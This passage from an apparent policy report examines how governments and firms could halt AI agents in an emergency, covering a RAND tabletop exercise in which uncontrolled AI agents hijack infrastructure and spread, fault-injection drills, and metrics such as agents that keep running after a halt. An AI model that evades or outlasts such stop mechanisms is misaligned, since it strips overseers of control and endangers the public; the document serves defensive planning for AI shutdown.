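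Part of the difficulty is the term "loss of control". Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that policymakers still lack a shared understanding of it, even though it appears in California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five levels of severity, which could help officials agree on when to act. Corrective measures no longer work at level five, so any authority to order a halt would have to begin well below that level.

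For the second RAND study, *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran the same two-hour exercise four times, starting in spring 2025. Across the four sessions, 50 participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and controls for water and power, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had done it and were spreading worldwide.

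Participants wanted to shut down the affected systems but thought the government had little ability to do so. They did not know which systems were most at risk, which infrastructure to disconnect first, or what else would break as a result. Private companies own most of these systems and some of the robots would be imports, so a shutdown would need cooperation from many firms, some of them abroad. Some participants thought the off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines, since software switches might be compromised too.

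The uncertainty about who was responsible mattered even more. Participants favoured preparing for a military confrontation if China had attacked, but wanted China's help to contain the agents if they were acting alone, and they could hardly do both. A few measures, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications, seemed sensible in either case, so these are the natural ones to authorise in advance.

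These were discussions, so they show what experienced people believed they lacked, but not how quickly anyone could halt a power company's AI. The scenario also assumed that the agents had already spread very widely. Even so, nobody playing a cabinet member had a prepared plan to use, and that gap does not depend on the scenario's details.

China may have an easier starting point. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) argues that the country's emergency management system, in place since the early 2000s, could be a foundation for handling AI emergencies. An existing chain of command would help decide who gives the order, but it would not make an AI system in a private data centre any easier to stop.

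### Rehearsing on live systems

To find faults that discussion exercises cannot reveal, such as an unplugged stop button, engineers break something on purpose and watch what happens. This is called fault injection. Netflix made the practice well known with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers are around to respond.

To test a halt for AI agents this way, engineers would first write down what they expect, such as all agents in a small group losing access within 40 seconds. They would then plant a harmless test agent that behaves suspiciously, or cut the group's link to the service that checks permissions. If the test began to harm customers, they would end it at once. After a success, they would try a larger group and then a harder case, such as the same fault with the telephones off and the duty officer unavailable. An automatic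 stop failed at OpenAI in September 2026, and a test like this might have revealed the problem before anyone relied on the stop.

Power companies can't cut off a city for practice, so most of their exercises are simulated. North American utilities have taken part in one, GridEx, every two years since 2011. Staff respond to imaginary cyberattacks and sabotage without touching the live grid. This tests whether people know whom to call and who may decide, but not whether the equipment responds correctly. In 2018, the US defence research agency DARPA held a more realistic exercise on Plum Island, off New York, in which engineers had to restart a small, isolated grid while a team of hackers kept trying to bring it down again. Few exercises test a restart under attack, which operators would face in a war.

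Switching to manual operation without warning tests staff as well as equipment. A manager at a water company could switch off the AI at one pumping station for a shift on a random day, with a supervisor ready to switch it back on. If the company announces the date, people will read the manual and bring extra colleagues, so the test will show how the company performs when it is prepared.

Unannounced drills carry their own risks. On 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency agency ran one at a change of shift. One officer mistook it for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had not prepared a cancellation message. It then began requiring two people to send an alert. Drills on dangerous equipment can do much more harm. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which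 staff had disabled some of its protection. A surprise drill should leave safeguards switched on for everything outside the test, and someone should have a cancellation message ready to send.

### What a drill should measure

The share of systems that stop can matter as much as the time they take to halt. If 990 of 1,000 agents stop instantly but the other ten run unnoticed for an hour at one action a second, those ten will take 36,000 actions, more than all 1,000 would take during a 35-second delay. Staff should therefore count actions in the records of the banks and suppliers that receive them.

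The people running a drill should continue it until normal service is back and record how long that takes. Slow restarts prolonged Google's outage in 2025 and several others in recent years. Small drills are cheaper but can miss this problem. Stopping every agent costs the bank $400,000 each time, while stopping 5% of them might cost $20,000, or $240,000 a year if done monthly. But 5% of the agents may restart smoothly even if restarting all of them together would overload the login service, so the bank also needs an occasional full drill at a quiet hour.

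*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) offers an argument for paying these costs. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become normal, and thinks companies and countries should judge AI by its benefits minus the cost of those accidents. On that view, a firm that recovers quickly could overtake one that adopted AI sooner. His scenarios are hypothetical, but the bank can calculate what drills are worth to it. If a halt does $100,000 of harm a minute, monthly drills pay for themselves if they shorten one real halt a year by two and a half minutes.

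Good drill results deserve some caution. If a halt works in all 12 monthly drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at the 95% confidence level. The drills will also probably have taken place in peacetime, with the network up and the staff rested.

Rehearsal for Patriot crews fell short in two other ways. Before 2003, crews practised set routines until they could pass an assessment. The Army later added cases like the two shootdowns to its training, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Drills should therefore include faults that the staff have never seen, chosen by someone outside the team.

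Training exercises before the war also revealed a serious problem that nobody fixed. The equipment meant to identify aircraft as friendly performed poorly in many of them. The Defense Science Board wrote that it remained "puzzled" as to why the fault had never attracted enough support for a proper repair. When a drill fails, one named person should have the money to fix the cause and a date for running the same drill again.
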